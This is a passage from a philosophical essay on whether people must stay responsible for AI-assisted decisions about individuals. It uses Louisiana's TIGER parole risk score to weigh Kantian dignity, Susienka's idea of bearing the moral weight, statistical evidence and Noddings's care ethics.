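# Dignity, Care and the Image of God as Grounds for Human Responsibility over AI Decisions

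## What is the claim that people must remain responsible for decisions made with AI?

Public bodies and firms use software to help decide parole applications, benefit claims, medical treatment, loans and, in war, targets. Each is a decision about a person, meaning a judgment that changes someone's liberty, health, income, standing or life. Some philosophers, theologians and lawyers hold that humans must keep moral authority over such decisions, and some of them hold this even where a machine would decide correctly. The claim is easy to agree with until one specifies what the machine does and what "responsible" means.

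### What the machine does

A machine can advise a person, who weighs its output along with other considerations. It can decide subject to review, so that its output stands unless a person steps in, or it can decide alone.

Louisiana has used one tool in more than one of these roles. According to ProPublica's *An algorithm deemed this nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner a ‘moderate risk’* (2025), the state's corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University built a risk-scoring system, TIGER, to work out which classes or counselling a prisoner needed. From 2018 the score was also one of several factors in the parole process. Under a 2024 law, only prisoners with a low-risk rating qualify for parole, and the rest cannot put their case to the parole board. About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, have moderate or high ratings, though not all of them would otherwise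 be eligible. A moderate or high rating is now enough by itself to rule out parole, whereas a low rating only makes a hearing possible, and the board still votes.

The middle role has a close model in English parole procedure, as the UK Supreme Court's *Osborn v The Parole Board* (2013) describes it. A single member of the Parole Board made a provisional decision in each case on the papers, and the prisoner could ask for an oral hearing. If a scoring system took the single member's place, the machine would decide subject to review.

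These roles are formal, and practice can differ from them. Delegation here means letting a system's output settle a decision, whether or not a person formally signs it. Before the 2024 law, former Louisiana board members told ProPublica, some members refused parole to anyone with a moderate or high score, although the score was formally only advice. Tony Marabella, a former judge on the same board, gave more weight to a prisoner's disciplinary record and completed programmes. The same tool, in the same formal role, could therefore amount to delegation for some members but not others.

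### What "responsible" means

People use the word "responsible" in at least three senses. One is causal, as when a storm is responsible for a power cut. A machine can be responsible for a death in this sense, but the debate over AI decisions is not about causal responsibility.

Another sense of responsibility is being accountable afterwards, when a person can expect questions about the decision, and blame, punishment or a demand for compensation if it was wrong. The last sense is taking the decision on oneself, which happens before and during the decision and does not depend on anything going wrong. A judge who passes a correct sentence has done nothing blameworthy, but she has still made the judgment her own and must be ready to stand by it in front of the person she sentences. Answerability, which means being the one who can be asked for reasons and who owes them to the person affected,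 belongs with both senses.

Being accountable for a decision and taking it on oneself usually go together, which is why ordinary speech calls both "responsibility". But there can be accountability without anyone taking the decision on themselves. A corrections department, for example, might be liable in court for every mistaken score without anyone in the department having thought about the prisoner. The dispute is largely about whether anything is wrong with that arrangement.

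### The responsibility gap

The philosophical debate began with accountability. The term "responsibility gap" dates from Andreas Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, which argued that the usual rules for assigning blame fail for learning machines. Matthias starts from the premise that we can fairly hold a person responsible only for what she controls. To have control, she must know the relevant facts, be able to decide freely, and have real alternatives.

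This works well enough with ordinary machines. The operator can learn from the manual what the device will do, and by running it as specified she accepts responsibility for the results. If the device departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible. Neither rule covers a machine that goes on learning after delivery. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that keeps adjusting itself to the building's traffic. One day it strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own parameters since it left the factory. A more serious case is a program for diagnosing lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. Its designers have made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. Some patients will suffer from those alarms, even though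 the designers have done the best they could.

A responsibility gap occurs when an automated system causes harm and it seems no one can fairly be blamed. Matthias did not think society could give up such machines, and he concluded that moral practice and legislation would have to deal with the gap.

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) draws a stricter conclusion for weapons. He imagines an aircraft directed by an artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms, and he asks whom a court should try.

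The programmers may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns from experience will make choices its makers could neither predict nor control. The commanding officer took a risk in sending the weapon out, much as an artillery officer does. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the officer would be punished for something outside his control. The remaining candidate for blame is the machine, but Sparrow argues that punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer in a way that would move us. He compares such weapons with child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but lack the understanding needed to be blamed. Since a just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, he concludes that deploying these weapons would be unethical.

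Both arguments depend heavily on the control condition, which critics can challenge. Legislatures can attach liability to people who controlled nothing, and Matthias notes that societies use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. These measures close the gap when a victim needs compensation, but they do less for a victim who wants to know whom to blame. Some troubling uses of software probably involve no gap. TIGER scores a prisoner mostly on facts about his past, but named legislators voted to make the score decisive, so we know who chose the Louisiana rule even if something is wrong with it.

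In a remark that goes further than the rest of his argument, Sparrow writes that the least respect we owe an enemy is that somebody either accepts responsibility for killing him or can at least be held responsible for it. A well-drafted liability rule might ensure that someone can be held responsible, but accepting responsibility is something a person has to do. If respect requires that acceptance, it requires it for lawful killings as much as for war crimes.

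### Objections that better engineering could remove

Most public criticism of automated decisions concerns error, bias and opacity, and the Louisiana case has all three. The factors in the score include work history, age at first arrest, past marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations, but not what a prisoner has done in prison to change. Experts told ProPublica that such a tool may correctly predict that 40 of 100 people will reoffend without being able to identify which 40. Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia School of Law, pointed out that a measure of past employment counts against people from poor neighbourhoods, and that police arrest Black people for drug offences more often than white people, although both groups use drugs at roughly the same rate. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old whom TIGER rated a moderate risk, said that prisoners have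 no idea how the scores work.

These complaints are serious, and for many prisoners they may matter most. But each is, in principle, a complaint about this particular tool. Engineers could add data on rehabilitation, drop the factors that stand in for race or poverty, and publish the weights. Somebody would still have to choose where "low" risk ends and which mistakes are worse, because data can't settle those questions. But a government could make that choice openly, and the tool could apply it faithfully. A human board does no better at judging individuals, since its members are also guessing which 40.

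The following sections examine the claim that something is wrong even when the machine's decision is correct and someone is liable for errors. This claim would still stand after all these repairs. Christine Susienka defended it in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), and the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas makes a similar argument in an interview, Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*. Even if AI systems did produce better outcomes, which he regards as a massive "if", he would still ask whether they could justify their decisions and be answerable for them, and whether anything would replace the reciprocity and solidarity that are possible when one human being judges another. Engineers could plausibly supply the justifications, or at least texts that serve as justifications, but it is much harder to say what improvement to a program would supply the reciprocity.

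Anyone who makes this claim must think that a decision is more than its output. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, traces the opposite view to an "optimizing mindset" among computer scientists and economists, who aim to fulfil as many human preferences as possible. If only results matter, there is nothing to object to in a correct decision, unless people happen to have a preference about who makes it.

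### Two refusals of parole

Parole is a good test because a hearing is plainly part of it. In 2021 Alonzo Allen, who had the same TIGER score as Alexander and a similar criminal history, appeared before the Louisiana board. When a member asked whether TIGER might be wrong, Allen said he thought it was. His warden spoke in his favor, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Alexander had a hearing scheduled for September 2024, but ProPublica reports that two months before it he learned by letter that he was no longer eligible. Prison officials had told him that nothing he did could change his score, which he compared to "walking into a brick wall".

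The two men got different results, so the contrast between them cannot isolate the claim. Alexander may simply be complaining that he is still in prison. A clearer example must keep the result the same.

Suppose a prisoner applies for parole. In one case, three board members read his file, hear him, question him and refuse. In the other, an AI system processes the same file and he receives the refusal by letter. Both decisions are correct, in that his risk of reoffending is above the legal limit, and both come with the same written reasons. The system is unbiased and open to inspection, and the state has accepted liability for any mistakes. What, if anything, is the moral difference between the two cases?

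One view is that a hearing is a way of collecting information, so a prisoner who is refused release loses nothing important if an AI system reaches the right verdict without one. This view has some merit, because a prisoner who wants to go home may not care much how he is refused, and a hearing that could never have gone his way can seem like a pretence.

English law has gone the other way. In *Osborn*, the UK Supreme Court held that an oral hearing not only helps the board to decide but also serves the prisoner's legitimate interest in taking part, where he has something useful to contribute, whatever his chances of release. The Parole Board then told its staff, in its *Practice Guidance for Referring Cases to Oral Hearings* (2013), that a hearing might now be due purely out of fairness to the prisoner, even if it would have no material effect on the outcome. American constitutional law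 gives prisoners less. In a Nebraska case of 1979, the US Supreme Court described the mere possibility of parole as no more than a hope, which does not by itself create a right to due process. The courts have therefore not settled the moral question.

*Osborn* also exposes a weakness in the example. The three prisoners who won that case were complaining about human beings who had decided on paper. Our two versions differ both in whether anyone hears the prisoner and in whether a person decides. We can separate these differences with two further versions, one in which an official refuses from the file without meeting the prisoner, and one in which a machine interviews him at length before refusing. If the official's refusal seems just as bad as the letter from the system, then what the prisoner lost was a hearing, and a machine might one day give him one. We have an argument for human authority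 as such only if something is still missing after the machine's interview.

### Four places to look for the loss

Four traditions try to explain what is missing. Kantian ethics, named after the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, holds that every person has dignity, a worth that has no price and no equivalent. Its modern followers often speak of recognition respect, Stephen Darwall's name for the respect we owe to someone simply as a person, whatever his merits. They think this respect is missing from the decision because nobody has treated the prisoner as someone who is owed reasons.

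Care ethics is a family of moral theories that start from relationships of need and response instead of general principles. On this view, what this man loses is attention, because nobody took in his situation or is there to respond to his reaction to the news.

The Christian doctrine of the image of God comes from Genesis 1:26–27, where God makes human beings in his image and gives them charge of the earth. In this doctrine, the prisoner has worth because he is made in God's image, but the people who should have judged him also lose something, because they have handed their responsibility to a machine. A 2026 papal encyclical discusses this theme.

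In restorative justice, the people involved in a harm usually meet to work out who was hurt, what they need and who must repair it. Its advocates object to giving a prisoner a decision in a letter from an AI system, because that leaves no one to answer the prisoner, put a wrong right or take part in forgiveness, all of which they believe should follow.

These traditions have separate origins, and care ethics developed partly as a criticism of principled morality like Kant's, but authors often cite them together. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026), a conceptual paper whose author discloses AI-assisted drafting, draws within a few pages on Kant's rule against treating people merely as means, on care ethics, and on justice as the restoration of trust. It also takes a principle for AI agents from the forbidden tree in Genesis 2, not from the verses on the image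 of God. Citing these ideas together doesn't show that they agree, and in the parole case they may well not. A Kantian might be content with a fair-minded official who gives the prisoner proper reasons and never thinks of him again, but a care ethicist would count that as a failure.

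## Does Kantian dignity forbid handing judgments about people to machines?

Kant never considered automated decisions, so anyone making a Kantian argument against them has to build it from what he wrote about persons. The main source is his *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785).

### Price, dignity and the formula of humanity

Kant divides things of worth into those with a price and those with a dignity. Something with a price has an equivalent that can take its place. Skill and hard work have a market price because they serve people's needs, and wit has an "affective price" because we enjoy it. Whatever has dignity is above all price and has no equivalent. An employer who loses a skilled worker can replace the skill by hiring someone just as good, but no one is an equivalent for the worker himself.

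Kant attributes dignity to morality, and to humanity so far as it is capable of morality. By "humanity" he means the rational capacity to set and pursue ends, so the idea covers every rational being and leaves open in principle whether a machine could have dignity. He grounds this dignity in autonomy. If a law came entirely from someone else's will, a person would need some interest, such as gaining a reward or avoiding a threat, to obey it, and her duty would then depend on that interest. But moral duties are unconditional, so she must be able to regard herself as the author of the law that binds her. The law-giving that determines the worth of everything else must itself have a worth beyond comparison, and any being who can take part in it shares that worth. Autonomy in this sense is a capacity, so a prisoner has it even if he has used it badly.

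Kant draws from this the formula of humanity, which requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means. The word "merely" matters because people use each other as means all the time without doing wrong, as when a passenger uses a bus driver to get to work. Kant's example of a wrong is a man who borrows money on a promise he knows he will not keep. The lender cannot possibly agree to being treated this way, or share the borrower's end.

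### Why "merely as a means" is not enough

When an AI system denies a prisoner parole by letter, does the state use him merely as a means? Holding him longer protects other people, so one could say that the state uses him for public safety. A human board that denies him parole because of his risk does the same. Both refusals are wrong if this treats him merely as a means, and otherwise we have so far found no objection to either in Kant's formula.

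The prisoner's wish to go home doesn't help the argument either. In a footnote, Kant rejects the rule against doing to others what you would not want done to yourself, partly because a criminal could use it against the judge who punishes him. Kant's test is whether the person affected could, as a rational being, share the end that an action serves, which he might be able to do even if he hates the result.

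Some automated decisions would fail this test. A parole service that let prisoners believe a board had read their files, when nobody had, would be acting like the lying borrower. A state that refused parole to a few safe prisoners to collect better training data would be treating their liberty as a mere resource. But a state can run an automated system without deceiving or exploiting anyone in these ways.

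The same difficulty arises in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022), which counts treating persons as mere means, instruments or objects as a possible violation of dignity, much as German constitutional lawyers do with their "object formula". The paper concedes, however, that human officials who work with personal data also treat people as numbers. It argues that full automation differs because the process usually takes in no further information about the person and his situation. That is often true, but a machine could gather the missing information by interviewing the prisoner at length.

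A Kantian objection to the letter therefore needs the further premise that deciding on grounds a person could accept is not enough to treat him as an end, and that someone must also recognise him as a person in the course of deciding. If this premise is true, the letter wrongs the prisoner even if it is correct. Kant's example of the false promise does not establish the premise, because the wrong there lies in what the borrower intends to do to the lender.

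### Darwall's two kinds of respect

Modern writers usually state the missing premise in terms of respect, a word that once mostly concerned rank. In *A Short History and Theory of Respect*, Mordacci argues that this hierarchical meaning is the fundamental one and credits the egalitarian meaning mainly to the Enlightenment, especially Kant.

Stephen Darwall's 1977 paper *Two Kinds of Respect* addresses a puzzle left by this history. Moralists say that every person is entitled to respect, yet we also think that people can deserve it or fail to. As Lingle explains in *Rethinking Respect*, Darwall answers that the word "respect" covers two attitudes. Appraisal respect is a positive assessment of a person or of her excellences of character, and people can merit more or less of it. Recognition respect is a disposition to give something appropriate weight when deliberating, and to act accordingly.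 We can have recognition respect for a law or a boundary. Respecting a person in this way means giving appropriate weight to the fact that she is a person.

A parole board may admire a prisoner for the way he has changed, but it owes recognition respect even to the man with the worst record in the prison. It owes no one admiration, so the complaint against the letter cannot be that the system failed to think well of him.

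Darwall's definition seems to favour critics of automation because it makes respect a matter of deliberation. If nobody deliberates about the prisoner, nobody gives his personhood any weight. But Lingle observes that recognition respect, unlike appraisal respect, looks behavioural. We normally respect other people's rights almost as a matter of course, by doing some things and not others. A system that released everyone legally entitled to release would outwardly do what respect for their rights requires.

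Lingle thinks respect involves more than behaviour. She derives respectful behaviour from a richer attitude, "perspectival respect", in which we are inclined to see things from another person's point of view because we value that point of view. People can behave respectfully without this attitude, but such cases are derivative. Someone who thinks the prisoner is owed this attitude will find the software's good behaviour insufficient.

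The definition also leaves open whose deliberation matters here, and when. A legislator drafting a parole law is deliberating too, and can give weight to the fact that the law will govern persons.

### Susienka on the person judged

Susienka places the deliberation firmly with the person who decides the individual case. Her argument about the one who is judged runs roughly as follows:

1. Every human being has dignity, and for that reason alone other people owe her recognition respect.
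2. When someone makes a high-stakes decision about a person to whom a role already ties him, recognition respect requires that somebody "bear the moral weight" of the decision.
3. To bear the weight is to endorse the judgment as one's own, for this particular person, knowing what it will mean for her life.
4. An AI system cannot do this, and someone who only passes on its output does not do it either.
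5. Whoever hands such a decision to an AI system therefore denies recognition respect to the person judged, even if the decision is correct.

The roles in the second premise are those of judges, doctors and citizens. A doctor has duties of care to her patients, a judge has duties of justice and respect to the defendants in his courtroom, and citizens have duties to one another. Susienka avoids the phrase "responsibility gap" because we already know from these roles who is responsible. She objects that this person has not taken up the responsibility. The roles also distinguish her examples from the case of a self-driving car, whose makers have no such relationship with the pedestrian it hits.

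She supports the fourth premise by saying that AI systems lack self-consciousness, a human body and the vulnerability that people share. She adds that even a system that could bear the weight would not stand in the relationships from which the duties come. This second argument looks weaker, because states create the relationship between judge and defendant by appointing the judge, who has usually never met the defendant. If a machine could do everything else the role requires, it is unclear why the state could not appoint it.

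Susienka sometimes describes bearing the weight of a decision as an act of endorsement and sometimes as an experience. She writes of an emotionally complicated state of bearing witness, and says we ought to feel something when we make a life-changing decision about another person. If the experience is essential, a great many human decisions don't meet the standard. A judge sentencing her thirtieth defendant of the week may feel nothing, but it would be strange to say that the defendant has received no human decision.

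A Kantian has a further reason to resist the emotional version. In the *Groundwork*, duty rests on the relation of rational beings to one another, not on feelings, impulses or inclinations. Susienka acknowledges that her conception of dignity is wider than Kant's. She grants that the source of dignity is contested, prefers an expansive account for now, and draws on Martha Nussbaum's idea of the central capabilities that people need for a flourishing life.

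Endorsement is closer to Kant's view and easier to provide. An official who reads the system's recommendation, thinks about the man it concerns, agrees with it and signs has arguably taken responsibility for the decision. Susienka doubts that officials in this position would often override the machine, but that doubt is about how people behave and does not affect the principle.

She also considers the objection that using AI courts for everyone would treat people as moral equals. She replies that these courts would treat everyone the same without anybody recognising the defendant as an equal. This reply will persuade only those who already accept her second premise, since her opponent thinks a state recognises people as equals by applying one fair law to everybody.

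### Susienka on the person who gives up the decision

Susienka thinks that people who hand over such judgments also degrade their own dignity. She borrows the philosopher John Dewey's idea that democracy depends on citizens having "effective responsibility" for their society, which they lose when they come to feel that their contribution does not matter. She expects that if software inferred what people want and acted for them, they would stop seeing themselves as responsible for the result.

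The more specific point about judges is that applying a law to the person in front of them makes them face the question of whether the law is any good. Susienka cites the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who holds that in a free society every statement of what the law requires is also a question about whether to follow it. She mentions people who defied the Fugitive Slave Act and juries that refuse to convict. Parole board members who had to refuse Calvin Alexander to his face might likewise have begun to doubt the Louisiana law that made his risk score decisive, whereas a system that sends letters would not.

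This argument applies even if we assume the machine is correct, because a system can apply a bad law correctly. But it is largely a prediction about what would happen as the practice spread, and Susienka supports it more with Dewey's theory than with evidence from places that have automated decisions. She accepts that the damage may be less acute in a single case.

Kant offers a closer parallel than the one she uses. He imagines a man who has a useful talent but neglects it for a life of amusement. Kant says this man fails to further the humanity in himself, though he does not destroy it. The duty to develop our abilities is therefore a wide one, which leaves us some choice about which to develop and when. If judging other people's cases is such an ability, a society that gave it up altogether would be doing something wrong, but a state that automated speeding fines and kept its juries probably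 would not be. A duty that the judge owes to herself also would not give any particular prisoner a claim against her.

### The exceptions

Susienka concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, most likely those that concern liberty, health and relationships. She wants public deliberation to settle which cases. She allows that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, for example where the alternative is a long delay in making policy or deciding a legal case. She would also let a person choose an AI judge if, say, they came from a group that the courts had long treated unfairly.

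These exceptions are sensible, but they fit badly with the idea of a worth above all price. Kant says we cannot weigh dignity against things that have a price. If a quicker decision can justify the loss, then either the prisoner has lost something other than dignity in Kant's sense, or the automated decision did not strictly violate dignity. Susienka can answer this because she distinguishes dignity itself, which many regard as inviolable, from treatment that degrades a person by failing to take their dignity seriously, which can be more or less serious. But then her conclusion is only that a human decision is an important good, which is weaker than a Kantian prohibition.

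If others owe recognition to the man who chooses an AI judge, he can presumably release them from that duty, but he cannot release the judge from what she owes to herself. By letting him choose, Susienka seems to treat the wrong to the person judged as more important than the wrong the judge does to herself.

### Does a statistical system judge only a type?

Susienka objects in part that AI systems reach their conclusions by drawing on large quantities of data about other people. She argues that she deserves a judgment about her own case, "not a report about people like me".

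The complaint applies to tools much older than AI. Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, traces them to Chicago in 1933, when a model sorted prisoners into nine groups by factors such as marital status, work history, arrest record and behaviour in prison. The parole board used it to see how often past members of a prisoner's group had been rearrested. Today's risk prediction tools use the same form of inference: this man has feature G, a proportion x of people with G reoffended, so we should be about x confident that he will. Critics say this makes it a crime to belong to a reference class.

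Courts have sometimes shared the worry. An American court convicted Charles Shonubi of smuggling heroin on eight trips, and at sentencing it multiplied the amount found on him by eight. He appealed successfully, and prosecutors then estimated the total from seizures from other smugglers who had used the same method and airport. Judge Newman sent the case back again because the figures were about drug trafficking in general, not about Shonubi.

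Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, calls the thought behind such rulings the "Powerful Intuition", the view that evidence about people who resemble you, however many there are, can never amount to evidence about you. His starkest example, taken from the literature on evidence, is a prison yard in which 99 of 100 prisoners attack a guard and nothing distinguishes the innocent man from the others. The probability that any given prisoner took part is 0.99, but most people are reluctant to convict on that basis. They might still convict on the word of an eyewitness who is less reliable than that statistic.

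Chiao does not think we can rely much on the intuition. We trust an eyewitness only because people in general are fairly good at recognising and remembering faces, which is itself a generalisation. Another suggestion is that individual evidence is caused by what the defendant did, as his DNA on a knife would be. But what he did can also help cause a statistic, since if Jones joined the attack, his joining is part of the reason the figure is 99 and not 98.

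Chiao's comparison of two bail decisions is the one that matters most for parole. In the first, a judge defers to a tool that weighs the arrested person's age, sex and alleged offence. In the second, a judge considers the same facts along with the person's demeanour, record, unstable employment and drug use, and orders detention. The second judge also relies on generalisations, drawn from what she believes about people who have no steady job or who avoid her eye. The main difference is that researchers have tested the tool's generalisations against data, while hers come from experience and professional opinion.

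Judges may not use much more information than the tools do. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes findings that simple decision trees using a few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions. This does not prove that the judges ignored everything else, since the other facts may point the same way in most cases. The same paper gives possible errors in the data and possible unusual features of a case as reasons to let a person override an algorithm. For example, a judge might notice that a prisoner with a long record is now too ill to leave his bed.

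That is a good reason to keep judges, but it concerns accuracy. We have assumed that the system's verdict on the prisoner is correct, so he is not an exception it missed. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) supports a different complaint, that a decision which can seriously harm someone should rest on "respectful deliberation" that weighs his unique circumstances. The prisoner could have a claim to this even if the deliberation would reach the same verdict as the rule.

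The paper connects this claim with "recognition dignity", legal scholar Neomi Rao's term for a dignity that demands esteem and respect for each individual's particularity. This differs from Darwall's recognition respect, which we owe to people for something they all have in common. Seymour, Binns and colleagues (2022), in *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems*, report a feminist criticism that Kant, by grounding respect in an abstract moral capacity, risks ignoring the personal and social characteristics that make each of us unique. If the critics are right, a Kantian who objects that nobody attended to this man in particular is relying on a tradition other than Kant's.

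Jorgensen cites a more Kantian objection to statistics from Ronald Dworkin, who thought it unjust to detain a person on an actuarial prediction, however accurate, because doing so denies his claim to equal respect as an individual. R. A. Duff argued similarly that respect for autonomy forbids us to call someone dangerous until his own criminal conduct has made him so. A free agent decides what to do, and we should not treat other people's choices as if they were his.

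This argument is strong against the tool in Chiao's bail example, because the court has not yet convicted the person it is about to detain. It is weaker for parole, where the applicant has been tried and is in prison because of his own conduct. Where the argument succeeds, it also applies to human forecasts, since a parole board that keeps a man in prison because men like him usually reoffend makes the same mistake as the software.

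### The Kantian case for a machine that follows rules

A Kantian can go further and argue that automation sometimes serves dignity better than a human judge does. Kant's ideal community, the "realm of ends", is a union of rational beings under common laws that each of them both gives and obeys. On this picture, respecting someone means putting him under the same justified law as everyone else. Bader's reading of Kant in *The dignity of humanity* supports this. He takes dignity to be a status rather than a kind of value, and humanity has that status because it brings a being within the domain over which our principles of action must be universalisable. If that is right, we honour a prisoner's dignity by acting on principles that could hold for everyone, including him, and it matters less whether anyone feels the gravity of his case.

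A fixed rule also protects him from other people's whims. While Louisiana's risk score was still officially only advice, a prisoner's chances could depend on how much weight that day's board members gave it. Humphries (2021), in *The Social-Relational View of Recognition Respect*, starts from Darwall's later work and argues that anyone who cares about this kind of respect has reason to embrace the republican ideal of non-vulnerability. Republicans, in the philosophical sense, think a person is unfree if he lives at the mercy of someone else's arbitrary power, even if that person treats him kindly. A discretionary board has some of this power over every prisoner who appears before it.

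A rule-bound system does not remove human beings from the decision either, because somebody wrote the rule. In *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment*, Mougan and Brand (2023) apply the formula of humanity to fairness metrics, which engineers use to check whether a system treats groups of people fairly. They object that the field mostly adds up benefits and trades them off against one another. Following the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard, they point out that the sum of what is good for me and what is good for you need not be good for anyone.

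This means that whoever sets a parole threshold needs a reason that each prisoner denied parole could accept. Suppose that 40 of every 100 prisoners above the threshold would reoffend. It is not enough to tell the other 60 that the crimes prevented outweigh their detention. There may be an acceptable reason for refusing them parole, since they are still serving sentences that a court has already imposed. A legislature would find it much harder to give such a reason for detaining people before trial.

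The Kantian defence of automation has limits too. People can regard themselves as authors of the law only if they can know what it is. Jorgensen would permit predictive tools only if the predictors are transparent and within people's deliberate control, and if any unavoidable burdens are fairly shared or outweighed by benefits to the same people. A short list of published factors might meet these conditions, but a model trained to find correlations in a vast database probably would not. Even if the state published every number in the model, nobody could use those numbers to decide how to live. The argument therefore supports a simple public rule over a more accurate system that no one can follow.

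Kantian dignity does not support Louisiana's rule. When Alexander was first arrested, he could not have foreseen that his age that day would later help bar him from a hearing, and officials told him he could do nothing to change the score. Treating him this way would be just as wrong if a clerk had added up the points by hand.

### Which premise decides the parole case

Suppose that, in the case of the two correct refusals, the law forbids releasing anyone above a certain risk. A Kantian who favours rules will say that the legislature has already made the moral judgment. On this view, only a factual question about one man's risk remains, and a well-tested system may be used to answer it. Any complaint he has is against the people who chose the limit, and they owe him reasons for it. It makes no difference whether he received a letter, an official refused him from the file, or a machine interviewed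 him first.

Susienka would say that the machine's interview does not help, because the machine cannot take responsibility for the outcome. She might accept the official's refusal if he thought about what it meant for this prisoner and made the judgment his own, although her remarks about being seen by another person suggest she would prefer the official and the prisoner to meet.

The two sides agree that the prisoner has dignity and that others owe him recognition respect. They disagree about whether people can show that respect in advance, by making a fair rule for everyone, or whether somebody must show it to each person when deciding their case.

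The *Groundwork* does not contain the stronger requirement. Kant assesses maxims, the principles on which people act. A system has no maxims, so we have to look at those of the people who install it. They might want every prisoner to receive the same treatment under a law they can defend to him, and a prisoner could will that too. Or they might want to stop thinking about prisoners altogether, like the prosperous man in one of Kant's examples who sees others struggling and asks what it has to do with him. Kant replies that the man cannot will his indifference as a universal law, because he may one day need help himself. Two states could therefore run identical software for these two different reasons, and only the second would be acting wrongly.

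Respect in advance therefore seems enough where lawmakers have made the judgment themselves and can defend it to those it affects. It is not enough where the law leaves a question open, such as whether a prisoner is ready for release, because no legislator has answered that question about him. If a system's score settles the question and nobody adopts the answer, then nobody has judged him at any stage, and Susienka's objection is strongest in this case. A legislature can avoid the objection by replacing the open question with a numerical limit, but it then has to justify the limit to every prisoner who is denied release because of it.

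## What does care ethics say is lost when no person makes the decision?

For a care ethicist, the refusal letter lacks attention to the prisoner. Lawmakers may be able to respect him in advance by writing a fair rule, but nobody can pay attention to him in advance. Care ethics dates from the mid-1980s, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* credits it mainly to the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings, who both accused traditional moral theory of male bias. Noddings is more useful here because she describes in detail what happens between a person who cares and the person she cares for.

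### What caring involves

Noddings (1984), in *Caring*, treats the relation between two people as the basic unit of ethics. She calls them the "one-caring" and the "cared-for", and uses "she" for the first and "he" for the second to distinguish them, though either can be a man or a woman. She called this a feminine approach to ethics in the book's original subtitle and a relational one in that of the 2013 revised edition.

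For Noddings, caring starts with engrossment, a receptive attention to how things are for the other person. She distinguishes this from imagining oneself in the other person's place, which can mean projecting one's own feelings onto them. Her example is a teacher who loves mathematics and has a pupil who hates it. The teacher's first idea is to get him to love it too. If the teacher were engrossed in him, she would ask what it is like to find the subject bleak and frightening, and what reason he could have for learning it anyway. Engrossment need not be intense or last long, but Noddings thinks there is no caring without it.

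The next part of caring is motivational displacement, in which the carer's energy moves towards the other person's needs and she feels she must act for him much as she would for herself. She need not do what he asks, since a parent can care for a child and still refuse him a sundae before dinner. Noddings contrasts this with a Mr Smith, who pays for his mother's nursing home, never visits, and points to the bills as proof that he cares. He has done something for her, but he mostly wants credit for doing his share.

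The relation is incomplete unless the cared-for receives the care. In Noddings's view, a man who stays away from the sick woman he loves because his visit would cause trouble in her marriage does care, but his caring never reaches her. A baby can respond to care by wriggling with delight in the bath, and a student by beginning to talk freely to his teacher, so the response does not have to be gratitude or a favour in return.

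An official could care for a claimant who is a stranger to her without feeling any affection for him. Noddings separates natural caring, which comes from love or inclination, from ethical caring. Getting up at night for one's own crying child is natural caring, and takes physical effort but no moral effort. Ethical caring is needed when the feeling doesn't come, because the carer is tired or dislikes the man in front of her. She can then draw on her memories of caring and being cared for, and on a picture of the person she wants to be.

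Noddings also distinguishes caring-for from caring-about. She thinks we can care about everyone, in the sense of staying ready to care for anyone we meet, but that we cannot care for everyone. Caring-about easily turns into mere talk. A minister who designs a humane benefits system, for example, cares about the claimants but may never have cared for any of them.

People who apply care ethics to technology often prefer the political theorist Joan Tronto, who divides care into four elements. *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams* (Parks, 2025) uses them as a checklist for AI systems. Attentiveness means that someone notices a need, and responsibility means that someone takes it on. Competence is the skill to meet the need, and responsiveness means that the person cared for can signal whether the care has helped. (Tronto calls the noticing "caring about",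 a phrase Noddings uses differently.) Tronto gives competence more weight than Noddings does, so for Tronto a warm doctor who prescribes the wrong drug has failed at care. Tronto's elements are also easier to divide among several people, which makes them more useful for thinking about a hospital or a prison service.

### From attention to decisions

*Caring* describes how a decision can lose its connection to the person it concerns, though the book is not about computers. When people set up an agency to meet a need, Noddings writes, "I must do something" turns into "Something must be done". Attention moves from the person to a problem, the agency writes rules, and its staff can follow every rule without being present to anyone. She accepts that carers must sometimes think abstractly and treat the other person's situation as data, but holds that they must turn back to him afterwards.

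One can extend this into an argument against automated decisions. A decision about someone ought to respond to his needs. Many of these are not recorded, and he may not have put some of them into words, so somebody has to attend to him to find out what they are. An automated system uses only the features that someone has chosen to record. Its decision may happen to suit him, but it is not a response to him, so the caring relation is missing even when the result is good.

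The claim about recorded features was easier to defend when the typical system was a points score like Louisiana's. A current language model can interview a prisoner for an hour, follow up a hesitation and ask what he is afraid of. A care ethicist can reply that it matters how one listens. Noddings says in a later piece, *caring in education*, that the carer's attention is "not merely diagnostic" and does not measure the person against an ideal fixed beforehand. *Care Ethics, Caregiving and Global Caring* describes this attention as non-selective and says the carer puts her own projects aside until she has heard what the other person is going through. A system that interviews a man to estimate his risk will listen for whatever bears on risk. But most parole boards will too, and an engineer could tell the system to listen more widely.

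The care ethicist has a better reply in motivational displacement, in which the carer temporarily lets someone else's concerns take the place of her own. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, repeats the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that computers "don't give a damn". If Haugeland is right, a system has no concerns to set aside, however well it listens. Experiments on human and AI empathy would not settle the matter, because they mostly measure how a message feels to the person who receives it, not whether the sender has set any concerns aside.

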